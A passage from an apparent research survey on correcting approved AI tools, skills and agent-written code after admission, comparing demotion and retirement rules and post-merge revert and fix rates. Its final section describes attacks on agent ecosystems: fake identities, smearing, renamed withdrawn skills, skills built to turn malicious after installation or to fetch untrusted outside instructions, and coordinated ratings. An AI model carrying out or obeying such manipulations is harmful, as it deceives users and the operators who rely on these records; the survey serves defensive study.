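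| Whole programs by qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Whole programs by GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

For the last three rows, Chen and colleagues let models write complete programs and counted only the wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input. GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the three models, wrote few wrong programs, so its percentages are uncertain, but the added input caught a much smaller share of its mistakes than of the other models'. If this holds more widely, stronger models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will get past the gate.

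A model can write the extra inputs too. Given only the release note and the visible requirements, GPT-5.6-luna wrote three inputs per task, which lowered the share of wrong repairs released to 7.0%, almost as low as with the researchers' single input. The researchers then tried to make this safer by keeping only the inputs for which the model labelled the program's old output as still correct. That raised the share to 15.7%, because the model had mislabelled many of the inputs that revealed the change. Tests that the repairing model wrote for itself also reduced wrong releases, but not by enough to rule out chance.

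Some wrong programs pass even a check that uses a good edge input. When Chen and colleagues added 233 fragments designed to match the old output on typical inputs, 16.8% of the wrong programs built from them passed such a check. Models rarely chose those fragments, so 16.8% is closer to a worst case than to the rate to expect.

The researchers wrote the tasks, the hidden requirements and the edge inputs, and they always knew what had changed. The invoice company isn't notified that it now has British suppliers. But a failure in use can supply the input that the gate lacked, as the invoice that exposed the date tool's fault did. The study didn't test inputs collected this way, but the fall from 41.0% to 6.5% suggests that adding a single well-chosen input could help a lot.

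### Demoting tools that return errors

Unlike those two studies, four other projects tried to make corrections after admission, all using benchmark or training tasks rather than live deployment. *AnyAct* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary use. Its agents choose from a large collection of existing tools, some of which call real online services. Agents did not make these tools, but the problem of deciding which ones to keep using is the same.

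AnyAct multiplies each tool's relevance to the task by a reliability score between 0.2 and 1. A tool with fewer than three calls has a score of 1. After that, the score depends on the success rate over the last 100 calls and on the current run of failures:

reliability = base score − streak penalty, but never below 0.2.

The base score is 1 if at least 40% of recent calls succeeded. Below 40%, it falls linearly to 0.2 when no calls succeeded. The streak penalty is 0.1 after three failures in a row, 0.2 after four, and 0.3 after five or more. A tool with a 20% success rate whose last four calls failed would have a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a relevance of 0.8 would count as 0.32. The score can recover when calls succeed again.

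Xu and colleagues tested this on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 multi-step tasks with 527 tools, and used another language model to judge the results. They compared the full system with a simple baseline and with a version without reliability scores.

| Model | Simple baseline | AnyAct without reliability scores | Full AnyAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 75% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 58% | 85% |
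| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 59% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 66% | 77% |

The scores added between 12 and 27 percentage points, which is the clearest measurement of the effect of demotion alone. For example, one web-search tool failed on all 38 of its calls because the search service was limiting requests. For a task about AI news, demotion moved that tool from first place to eighteenth. The agent saw only the top 15 tools, so it used working news tools instead.

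However, the collection had no gate that tested tools before use, so it probably contained more broken tools than a well-run library would. Demotion would probably help less in a well-run library. The experiment doesn't measure how much less, because it never combined demotion with such a gate.

The rule also finds only tools that fail very often, and its thresholds are much better suited to detecting service outages than wrong answers. A tool that fails on half its calls keeps a full score except during a run of failures. The defective tools in the earlier examples, which fail on 10% of calls, would rarely lose rank. AnyAct also counts a call as a success if the tool reports no error, so it would miss the date tool's silent misreadings.

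With three of the four models, demotion also made agents fail some tasks that they had solved without it. Xu and colleagues think this probably happened because some unreliable tools had no substitute. A tool that works one time in four is still worth calling if nothing else can do the job. A demoted tool may also recover less easily than the formula implies, because it gets no calls while it is outside the top 15.

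### Comparing the gate with later retirement

Two projects that manage libraries of skills check skills before admitting them and can remove them later. Both projects tested the system without each of these mechanisms in turn to see what it contributed. In both, a model with fixed weights does the tasks, while an optimising model writes and revises the skills.

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one general skill and at most one specialist skill for the type of task. To check a new specialist skill, the system runs the same tasks three times with it and three times without it. To be accepted, the skill must produce enough extra successes compared with both the runs without it and the past record, and the gain must appear in enough of the repetitions. It must also cause no more than a set number of failures on tasks that used to succeed every time. Finally, the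 system tests the skill on a separate set of validation tasks.

A skill that passes becomes an apprentice. It starts serving tasks at the next training step, and the optimising model revises it based on the results until it counts as established. The system keeps testing each specialist on a fixed set of tasks and compares its success rate with the rate at admission, over the same number of runs. If the rate stays lower by more than a tolerance, the system retires the skill to a draft, which the optimising model can rework and resubmit. Feng and colleagues don't give a value for the tolerance, so another team would have to choose its own.

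Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, use two running scores. Utility follows the results of the tasks that used the skill:

new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average result in this round.

The optimising model reads records of the agent's work and votes for or against a skill, which raises or lowers the skill's confidence by one. The system retires a skill when its utility falls below a set threshold or its confidence falls below zero. The skill's name goes into a "graveyard", and no new skill may use it. The gate is simpler than EvoMoSkill's. A revised library replaces the old one only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks.

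Utility reacts quickly. A skill with a utility of 0.80 drops to about 0.17 after three rounds in which every task that used it fails. But utility measures how well those tasks went, not how much the skill helped, so a better skill can again look worse if it is used on harder tasks.

| System and test | What the researchers removed | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| EvoMoSkill, three benchmarks and three models | Retirement | 9.7 |
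| Same | Limit on ruined tasks at admission | 6.4 |
| Same | Validation tasks at admission | 5.0 |
| SELM, spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 | Graveyard | 6.1 |
| Same | Whole admission gate | 14.0 |

In EvoMoSkill, retiring skills improved scores more than either of these admission checks did. It helped in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, by 3 to 16 points. This doesn't show that retirement helps more than the whole gate, because Feng and colleagues removed only one check at a time. Hu and colleagues removed the whole gate, and the agent then scored 42.5%, slightly below the 44.3% it had scored with no skills. On that evidence, self-written skills are worth having only with a gate, and later correction adds to the benefit. But Hu and colleagues' result comes from one benchmark and one model. The result for the graveyard also doesn't separate the benefit of retiring a skill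 from the benefit of blocking its name.

EvoMoSkill had the outright best score in 23 of 25 comparisons across five benchmarks and five models, against six alternatives that included using no skill. SELM led in 22 of 24 comparisons across four benchmarks and three models. These comparisons test whole systems, so they provide little evidence about retirement in particular.

EvoMoSkill retires skills using evidence from its own training, rather than a record of use, so it corrects mistakes made during that training. The tasks are fixed and the model doesn't change, so a skill's performance can decline only by chance or because the optimising model has revised something. Both libraries were frozen before the final test, so nothing that happened in it could demote a skill. The date tool's problem, in which new suppliers arrive and an unchanged tool becomes wrong, did not occur.

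### Withholding a skill to see whether it helps

In *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026) measure what a skill contributes much more directly. Their agent learns by reinforcement, meaning it tries tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. At each training step, it makes eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The system finds skills that seem relevant, then tosses a separate coin for each skill on every attempt to decide whether the agent sees it.

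Suppose the agent sees a skill in five of the eight attempts and succeeds in four of those, but in only one of the three attempts without it. The estimated benefit is 4/5 − 1/3, or about 47 percentage points. Since all eight attempts are at the same task, its difficulty cannot distort the comparison, and the separate coin tosses keep one skill's effect from being attributed to another. Eight attempts are too few for a reliable estimate, so the system calculates the skill's utility by averaging many such comparisons. It gives more weight to comparisons with more attempts and a more even split between attempts with and without the skill, and gradually discounts old ones. The system also tracks mastery, the agent's success rate when it does not see the skill.

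These two numbers, with their standard errors, decide what happens to a skill:

- *Protection*: no skill can leave the library until it has at least ten comparisons.
- *Removal*: a skill is harmful if its utility plus two standard errors is below zero. It leaves permanently, and the system rejects any later skill whose text is too similar.
- *Retirement*: a skill about a whole type of task retires if its utility is zero or less and its mastery, minus two standard errors, is at least 50%. Mastery must also be at least the agent's usual success rate on such tasks without any skills of this kind. A retired skill can come back if the agent starts failing again.
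- *Eviction*: if the library holds more than 300 skills of one kind, those with at least ten comparisons and a utility of zero or less leave, lowest first. If there are none, the library may exceed the limit.

Blocking similar text keeps out bad advice more reliably than SELM's graveyard, where the same advice could return under a new name. It also makes a wrong removal more harmful. One removed skill had an estimated utility of −0.11, while a skill that survived to the end of training had 0.07 after 310 comparisons. With effects this small, an estimate from ten comparisons will often have the wrong sign.

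The system applies its two-standard-error limit after every training step without correcting for repeated checks, so it will permanently exclude some harmless skills by chance. Removals for harm were rare, so the damage was probably small, but a company that plans to check daily for years should instead use one of the sequential tests described earlier.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With its skills available, the agent succeeded in 78.1% of 128 games in familiar rooms. The better of two rival skill systems reached 66.4%, and ordinary training without skills reached 58.6%. To test the effect of removing skills later, they ran a version that admitted skills as usual but never removed any. It scored 71.9%, a difference of eight games, which could easily be chance. The gap was larger when they took the skills away at test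 time, with the full system scoring 72.7% and the version that never removed skills scoring 53.1%. Agents trained with a library that was never cleaned up apparently came to depend on it.

Randomly withholding skills adds no work in training, because the agent makes eight attempts anyway. In a working company, withholding a skill means doing a real task without help that might have been useful, so the company would want to do it less often and would learn more slowly. Another drawback, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that a harmful skill stays in the library until enough comparisons accumulate. They say that use outside simulated benchmarks would need additional checks that don't wait for statistical evidence.

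### When a skill makes no difference

A skill may show almost no measured benefit because the agent has learned to do the task unaided, or because the agent fails whether or not it has the skill. Suppose the invoice company has one skill for reading British dates and another for reading handwritten invoices. If a new model reads British dates correctly without help, the company can retire the first skill. If the agent misreads handwriting with or without the second skill, that skill needs repair, since deleting it would leave the problem unsolved.

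Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, measured how often a simple rule confuses skills a model no longer needs with skills that leave it failing either way. They drew skills from a public collection, had one model write a task for each that required what the skill taught, and had another, Qwen3.6-27B, try the task three times with the skill and three times without. A published rule retires a skill when the model's scores with and without it differ by less than 0.10. The rule removed 61.3% of the skills the model no longer needed, but also 57.5% of those where it failed either way. In the clearest cases, 82 skills had perfect scores in both conditions and 18 had zero in both, and the rule treated them alike. More runs of the same task would not help, because the difference really is zero in both groups.

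The researchers propose instead retiring a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it. On the same data, this rule removed 77.1% of the unneeded skills and none of those where the model failed with or without the skill. The zero is true by definition, because the researchers used the same low scores to identify the second group. When they classified the skills on one task and applied the rules on a different task, the new rule wrongly removed 14% of that group, compared with 45% for the old rule.

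A high score without the skill can also mislead, because the task may have been too easy to require it. Wang and colleagues therefore trust a task only if at least one other model does clearly better on it with the skill than without. Of the tasks on which Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 0.8 without the skill, only about 53% met this condition.

The study defines a wrong retirement as a mistake but does not measure the harm it does. Deleting a skill that doesn't help makes no difference on the next handwritten invoice, because the agent would fail with or without it. The harm comes later, if the company records handwriting as something the agent has mastered and stops trying to fix the problem. The deleted skill might also have worked for a different model.

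The system that Zhu and colleagues built handles this problem well in its retirement rule, which requires high mastery and so would keep the handwriting skill. Its eviction rule handles the problem badly because it depends only on utility, so a crowded library could still lose that skill. When training began from the basic model, the system retired 14 skills and removed 497 in other ways, mostly by eviction. Nearly all the removals therefore came from rules that did not test whether the agent could manage without the skill.

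Even the better rule gives inconsistent verdicts. Wang and colleagues had a second task for 135 of the skills and checked whether it led to the same verdict as the first. Agreement was 0.42 for the rule based on unaided scores and 0.23 for the rule based on differences, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The verdicts also varied between models. The invoice company should therefore test its date skill on several tasks before retiring it. If the company runs two models, it may find that only one of them needs the skill.

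## AI-written code tracked after it was merged

The experiments on tools and skills involved a few hundred items at most. AI agents have submitted hundreds of thousands of code changes to public repositories, where anyone can see which changes the maintainers approved and what happened to them afterwards. This is the largest body of approvals with observed outcomes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Duma and colleagues and found that maintainers merged (accepted into the shared code) 71% of them. Researchers have followed many such changes for weeks or months.

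### What each outcome says about an approval

A merge records only the decision to accept the code, and that decision is a rough guide to quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that decisions to merge or reject reflect both the agent's ability and the project's way of working. *Who Finishes the Job?*, by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), cites the study as finding that only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

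A revert undoes a merged change, so it is the clearest sign that somebody regretted the approval. It doesn't prove that the code was defective, since a team may also revert a sound change that clashes with another one. A follow-up fix repairs the change instead of removing it, which suggests that the change was worth keeping but the review missed something. Churn, the amount of later editing, is the weakest of these measures because people also edit sound code to extend it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) estimates that only about one in four later modifications repairs a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

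If the date tool were a merged change and an engineer later fixed it to read British dates, the record would contain the fix and a little churn, but no revert. It would contain no sign of a silent failure.

### Reverts across five agents

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Between December 2024 and July 2025, agents wrote about 23,000 of them and people wrote the rest.

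| Author | Merged changes | Reverted within 90 days | Odds of a revert relative to human changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | – |

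Developers reverted Codex's changes at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. The estimate for Claude Code is imprecise because it rests on only 267 changes, and the odds of a revert could be anywhere from 40% lower to 36% higher than for a person's change.

The human changes come from 810 repositories where agents also worked. But agents opened only 9,750 pull requests in those repositories, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes must come from other repositories. Codex's low rate may partly reflect where people used it.

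Kraishan found reverts by checking later commits (saved sets of edits) to the file that each pull request had changed most, and flagging those with revert-style messages. This method misses bad code that developers rewrite without calling it a revert. It can also count a commit that reverts somebody else's change to the same file, so a change to a frequently edited file is more likely to count as reverted, whoever wrote it.

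Kraishan measures churn by dividing the number of follow-up commits by the size of the original change, which favors large changes. Claude Code's changes needed the least later work by this measure, but its median pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people. Three follow-up commits amount to 5.8 per 100 lines on a 52-line change and 0.6 on a 495-line one.

Rahman and colleagues applied the same churn design to a sample of 2,802 merged pull requests from 215 repositories. Once they adjusted for differences between repositories, no agent's code differed significantly from people's in churn. They did not repeat the revert comparison in the table above, so nobody has checked whether its results hold after the same adjustment.

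Their results for Devin suggest that its code might not hold up well. They measured how soon somebody changed or deleted its lines, and compared this with human code in 22 defensible ways. When they treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only three did. When they compared code only within repositories, none did. However, only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and people's, so this last comparison could detect only differences of about threefold or more. It could have missed a real effect as small as the 1.3 in the revert table.

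### Code that passes review and costs more to run

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million changes made from April 2025 to April 2026 at a large technology company that the researchers, who work at Google, do not name. The company's editing tools log whether a model or a person produced each piece of text, so the researchers did not have to infer authorship from signatures. By the end of the period, AI was producing nearly 70% of new code.

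They examined C++, a language common in programs that must run fast. AI-generated changes failed to compile about 1.3 times as often as human ones, and reviewers opened 1.92 times as many discussions that the author had to resolve before submitting. After submission, developers reverted AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. Apparently the AI-generated code was worse at first, but the checks before submission caught most of the serious faults. Another possible reason for the low revert rate is that AI-generated changes contained a larger share of brand-new code, which fewer existing programs depend on.

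Tran and colleagues tracked about 6,000 mostly AI-written functions (named blocks of code) and about 6,000 mostly human-written ones with similar amounts of editing. Over the year, compute use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-written functions and 1.25 times for the human-written ones. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times its starting level for the AI-written functions, against 1.25 times for the others. The AI-written code contained about twice as many loops, relied less on optimised shared libraries, and copied data more often than necessary. The reverts did not reveal these differences, since nobody has an urgent reason to revert code that is slow but correct.

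The researchers suspected that tired or over-trusting reviewers were letting inefficient code through, but they found no clear link between review effort and the survival of such code. Changing the model's instructions seems more promising. When they had a model rewrite 50 functions and told it which inefficiencies to avoid, targeted warnings per function fell from 1.26 to 1.12. The improvement and the test were both small, but this approach uses evidence from production to improve code before it reaches review.

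### Fixes that people checked

A follow-up fix is evidence against an approval only if it repaired a fault in the approved change, not an older one nearby. To check this, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first selected "fix" pull requests that were merged into the same repository within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files, excluding routine files such as changelogs. Two of the researchers then judged 50 pairs of changes and agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the remaining pairs. In a later check, a person agreed with 54 of 60 fixes that the model had confirmed.

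Of 4,505 agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. A team that relied on candidate fixes would therefore have suspected about five times as many approvals as the confirmed fixes supported.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people only over the period that both groups covered. A confirmed fix followed 3.68% of agents' changes (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063), a raw difference of about 13 fixes per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is the best evidence that reviewers approve faulty changes from agents more often than from people, but it rests on 169 changes with fixes, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Half of the fixes arrived within the first week.

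Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes of the five agents, 5.5%, but the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data. Devin had the highest revert rate but a fix rate of only 3.7%. The samples overlap only partly, and the differences in fix rates may be due to chance or to the projects involved. Even so, a company choosing between the two agents would favor Codex if it compared revert rates and Devin if it compared fix rates. Perhaps people who use Codex tend to patch a faulty change when others would revert it.

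### Why a raw count of fixes misleads

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

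If weaker review had let more defective AI code through, the developers who merged it should have had more bugs to fix, and at first sight they did. In the seven days after merging a change with the company's AI label, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging a change without the label. The usual rate was 45.5%, so this is an increase of about 12%. A manager who had only that figure might reasonably have made review of AI-written code stricter.

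But a developer who submits more work will also submit more fixes, including fixes for code unrelated to the first change. He and colleagues therefore ran a placebo comparison with an outcome that defects should not affect, which was how often the same developers opened a pull request for a new feature. This was also more common after AI-labelled changes, by 4.8 points from a usual rate of 58.0%. They directly estimated the gap between the two effects at 0.3 points, well within chance (*p* = 0.78), and at 0.6 points over 14 days. The developers were busier after AI-labelled changes, but there was no sign that they spent a larger part of their effort on repairs.

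The 45.5% figure should have raised suspicion. By this count, nearly half of all changes had a fix within a week, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could confirm a fix for fewer than 5% of agents' changes within a month. The settings differ, but most of the fixes the company counted were probably for something other than the change being tracked.

The placebo comparison does not rule out that AI-written code causes more defects. The *p*-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so a real increase of up to 2.4 points is possible. The count also leaves out repairs by the developer's colleagues and doesn't check whether the fix touched the same files. As developers used AI more, their bug fixes rose to 2.6 times the earlier number, while their features rose to 2.1 times. He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether these fixes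 repaired old faults or new ones.

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests after the change in policy, but this doesn't mean there were fewer of them. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the model predicts 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, which lowers the share by about a fifth. He and colleagues also report that AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. That figure counts pull requests that undo earlier work, so it doesn't show how often developers later undid the AI-labelled ones.

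### Disagreement about what counts as a defect

Other studies measure defects across whole repositories, and their results conflict on whether agents cause more of them. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written lines changed about as often as human-written ones overall, but their rate of corrective changes was 46% higher. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to be the source.

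Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers identify bug fixes. The second study searched commit messages for words such as "fix", "fail" and "resolve". Xia and Miller also relied mainly on rules, but used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues tested simple keyword rules of their own against 618 commits that people had labelled, and agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Three language models scored about 0.70, roughly the same as the agreement between two people. In one example, the keyword rules counted a code-style cleanup as a bug fix because its commit message began with "fix".

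Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own data. Keyword-based labels put the corrective rate of agent code 32% below that of human code, while labels from language models put it 37% above. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's own labels agreed much better with a human check of 100 commits, so their 46% may well be right, but a team should have someone read a sample of the fixes before trusting a fix rate.

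### What else drives reverts

A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and decides to revert the change instead of patching it or leaving it alone. If only faults led to reverts, the revert rate would be the share of changes with faults, times the share of faults that developers notice, times the share of noticed faults that they handle by reverting. Suppose 10% of one agent's changes are faulty, developers notice 90% of the faults, and they handle 60% of those by reverting. The revert rate is 5.4%. Another agent whose changes are faulty twice as often would have a lower revert rate, 2.4%, if developers noticed only 40% of the faults and handled 30% of those by reverting.

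Task type affects all three shares. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, compared with 71% of their changes overall, and documentation errors rarely break anything. An agent that people use mainly for documentation will therefore have a low revert rate, whatever its skill at programming. Kraishan's data do not adjust for this, since users choose which agent gets which job. A large change can be more likely to be reverted because it has more places for a fault, or less likely because other developers may soon build on it, which makes a revert more difficult and a patch more attractive.

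Results vary even more between repositories than between tasks. In one repository that Rahman and colleagues studied, later commits modified 17% of the lines from agents such as Copilot and 93% of the human-written ones. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. A single project can also dominate an agent's average. For example, one pull request contained 41.7% of all the Devin lines in their data.

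Close monitoring raises the number of reverts by exposing faults that would otherwise stay hidden. A payment service with alarms and a support desk may have more reverts than a hobby project with worse code. Code that nobody runs any more attracts no complaints, fixes or reverts, so its approval looks perfect. Public repositories seldom show which code is in use, but a company can check its own execution logs and exclude changes that nobody ran during the follow-up period. The AI monitoring of deployed code that Aleti and colleagues propose would also help identify such changes.

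Quick edits are also poor evidence of failure. When Devin modified its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these edits and found that 14 continued the original job or started the next item in a planned series.

### Setting review depth from a team's own records

A team can still learn a lot from outcomes if it compares similar work. For each merged change, it could record the agent, task type, size, repository and depth of review, and whether a confirmed fix or a revert followed. If one agent's database changes need repairs more often than other agents' in the same repository, the team has a reason to require a second reviewer for them. It could approve the same agent's documentation changes after a quick look.

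The main obstacle is the number of changes this requires. A team needs about 430 merged changes from each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing revert rates of 6.1% and 11.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing fix rates of 3.68% and 2.34% takes about 2,500 from each. A team that merges 100 changes a month from each agent would wait four or five months for the first comparison and just over two years for the second. Splitting the results by task would take much longer.

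A team can get a usable estimate sooner by combining its own results with data from the rest of the company. Suppose developers revert 10% of agents' changes overall, but have reverted three of the first 12 database changes from one agent, a raw rate of 25%. If the team gives the company-wide rate the same weight as 50 changes, its estimate is (5 + 3)/(50 + 12), or about 13%. That may justify somewhat closer review, but probably not a ban. The team's own results will count for more as they accumulate.

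Some warning signs appear before the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, among changes in the same repository, one that took ten times as many commits to finish had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix. A team could send changes with unusually many commits to a second reviewer without waiting to see whether they need fixes.

The benefit of deeper review is harder to estimate from past records. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-point increase in the share of changes a project merges without review, the maintenance burden of its agent-written code was about 6% higher. This suggests that review helps, but projects that skip it probably cut other corners too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found the opposite pattern within repositories, where changes with more review comments were more likely to need a fix later. Presumably reviewers comment most on changes that already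 look troublesome. A team could separate these explanations by giving a full review to a random tenth of its routine changes and comparing how often those changes needed repairs with how often the rest did.

When reviewers check an agent's code more closely, they catch more of its faults before merging, so fewer need fixing later. If the team set the level of review by later fixes alone, it would soon relax the review again, even if the agent had not improved. The team should therefore also count the faults that reviewers catch before merging.

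### Why averages by vendor go stale

A product's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Kraishan's paper appeared in September 2026, but its newest pull requests date from July 2025. Rahman and colleagues, summarising their earlier study, report a shift within a much shorter time. People modified Devin's lines at 0.95 times the rate for human-written lines over the whole study, which isn't a clear difference, but at 0.61 times that rate for pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards. Devin may have improved, or people may have started using it for different work.

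The places where people use an agent change too. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened 780 pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues had studied, and 724 of those were in one repository. Over the same months, maintainers merged about 76,000 pull requests from Google's agent Jules, which is not in the original data.

Even the two company studies could not track results for individual models. He and colleagues had no record of which model a developer used, and the data available to Tran and colleagues pooled several generations of models. A team that wants its review rules to stay accurate should log the model version with every code change. When an agent's model version changes, the team could return that agent to the default level of review and give its old results less weight, much as the invoice company would send an edited tool back through the gate.

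## Manipulation of usage signals

The developers who reverted or repaired merged code had no obvious reason to fake a revert, but tool authors may have a reason to fake evidence if that evidence affects their income. Suppose the invoice company opens its library to outside suppliers, pays them for each call, and lets agents pick the highest-ranked tool for a job. The date tool's supplier would then earn more if the tool looks reliable, and a rival would earn more if it looks unreliable.

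### Ways to falsify a record

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that appear to be independent. Whitewashing means escaping a bad record by starting again under a new name. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) traces Sybil attacks to Douceur (2002) and whitewashing to Friedman and Resnick (2001). A party can also smear a rival with false reports of failure, or behave well until others trust it and then stop.

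| Manipulation | Example with the date tool | What goes wrong in the correction loop |
|---|---|---|
| Many identities | The supplier's own accounts report hundreds of successes | One party's evidence counts as evidence from many |
| New name | The supplier resubmits the withdrawn tool as a different product | Demotion has no lasting effect |
| Smearing | A rival's accounts report errors that never happened | The company demotes a sound tool |
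| Good behaviour until trusted | The supplier alters the tool after a year of clean calls | Past outcomes stop predicting future ones |

A rule that demotes tools quickly makes it easier to discredit a tool with false failure reports. In the earlier calculation, one failure raises the odds of a defect far more than one success lowers them. The supplier would need about 24 false successes to offset one real failure, while a rival could get a new tool demoted with two false failures. The sequential test limits wrongful demotions to 5% of sound tools only if the reports are true.

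An agent or skill that behaves well at first and then changes is harder to handle with statistics, because its earlier record may be entirely genuine. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that a user's approval of a skill applies to its name, not to a particular version, so an altered skill keeps the old approval. They cite a report by the security company Snyk on skills that were harmless at first but built to turn malicious once enough people had installed them. Tying each approval to an exact version would stop some of this, but not a skill that reads instructions from an outside website, since the website can change while the skill's files stay the same. Li and colleagues also cite a survey of 142,836 skills, in which about one in eight relied on untrusted outside instructions.

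A withdrawn skill can also return under a new name. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious skills that reappeared under new names or new authors, and one party that had published more than 40 skills built on the same pattern. Copies of a withdrawn skill may survive even if it is never renamed. In a July 2026 campaign described by Li and colleagues, the hosting sites removed the malicious skills within twelve hours of a warning, but copies remained on other sites and on the machines of people who had installed them. A library that rejects text resembling a retired skill, like the one Zhu and colleagues built, would keep out the closest copies.

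Xia and Wang cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that someone with enough false identities can always manipulate a reputation score that treats all participants alike. A company can make this manipulation harder, or it can decide in advance to give some participants' evidence more weight.

### Coordinated ratings in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company runs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in early 2026 to mid-May, a total of about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings.

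Most of the registered agents were placeholders. On Ethereum, only 3% had a valid registration file and offered a service. Suspicious ratings were most common among these agents, which are the ones a customer might hire. Of the 253 that had ratings, 205 (81%) had at least one from reviewers who appeared to be coordinated, compared with 26% of all rated agents on Ethereum, including placeholders.

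The 81% is a share of agents. Suspicious reviewers gave 61% of these agents' ratings. When Xiong and colleagues removed those ratings, 61 agents had none left, and the scores of the other 144 affected agents fell by a median of 15.9 points.

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewer accounts whose first money came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts. This can flag innocent people, since an employer may set up accounts for several employees, and a currency exchange may send first payments to thousands of unrelated customers. The researchers excluded money that came from programs on the ledger because many unrelated people may use the same program, but ordinary accounts can also pay unrelated people. They call the flagged groups "candidates" and don't estimate how many are innocent. The method can also miss coordinated accounts with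 separate sources of money, so the true figure could be above or below 81%.

In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour suggests coordination. On Base, one operator had funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts were never active again. Eighty independent customers would be unlikely to behave this way.

The motive is less clear. On Base, suspicious reviewers had rated 96% of all rated agents, including 11,618 that had no registration file. Where agents also had other ratings, the suspicious ones had typically lowered their scores, by a median of 0.2 points on Base and 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Suppliers promoting their own agents would not lower their scores. Automated programs that rate everything they find seem a better explanation on these two chains, while the Ethereum results look more like promotion.

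Scores in this registry are easy to manipulate. An agent's owner may not rate it, but the registry checks only the account, not the person behind it. On each of the three ledgers, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. The median price of leaving a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two, and one top rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. The median agent with traceable payments on Base had received only 70 cents, but that was still 259 times the price of a rating there.

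Reviewers could attach proof of payment, but the registry never checked it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof came from suspicious reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues recommend checking that the reviewer paid the agent, replacing the average rating with a median or similar measure, and limiting each reviewer's influence. They would apply the limit to groups of accounts funded from the same source, since a limit on single accounts would only encourage people to open more.

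### Inflated popularity in skill marketplaces

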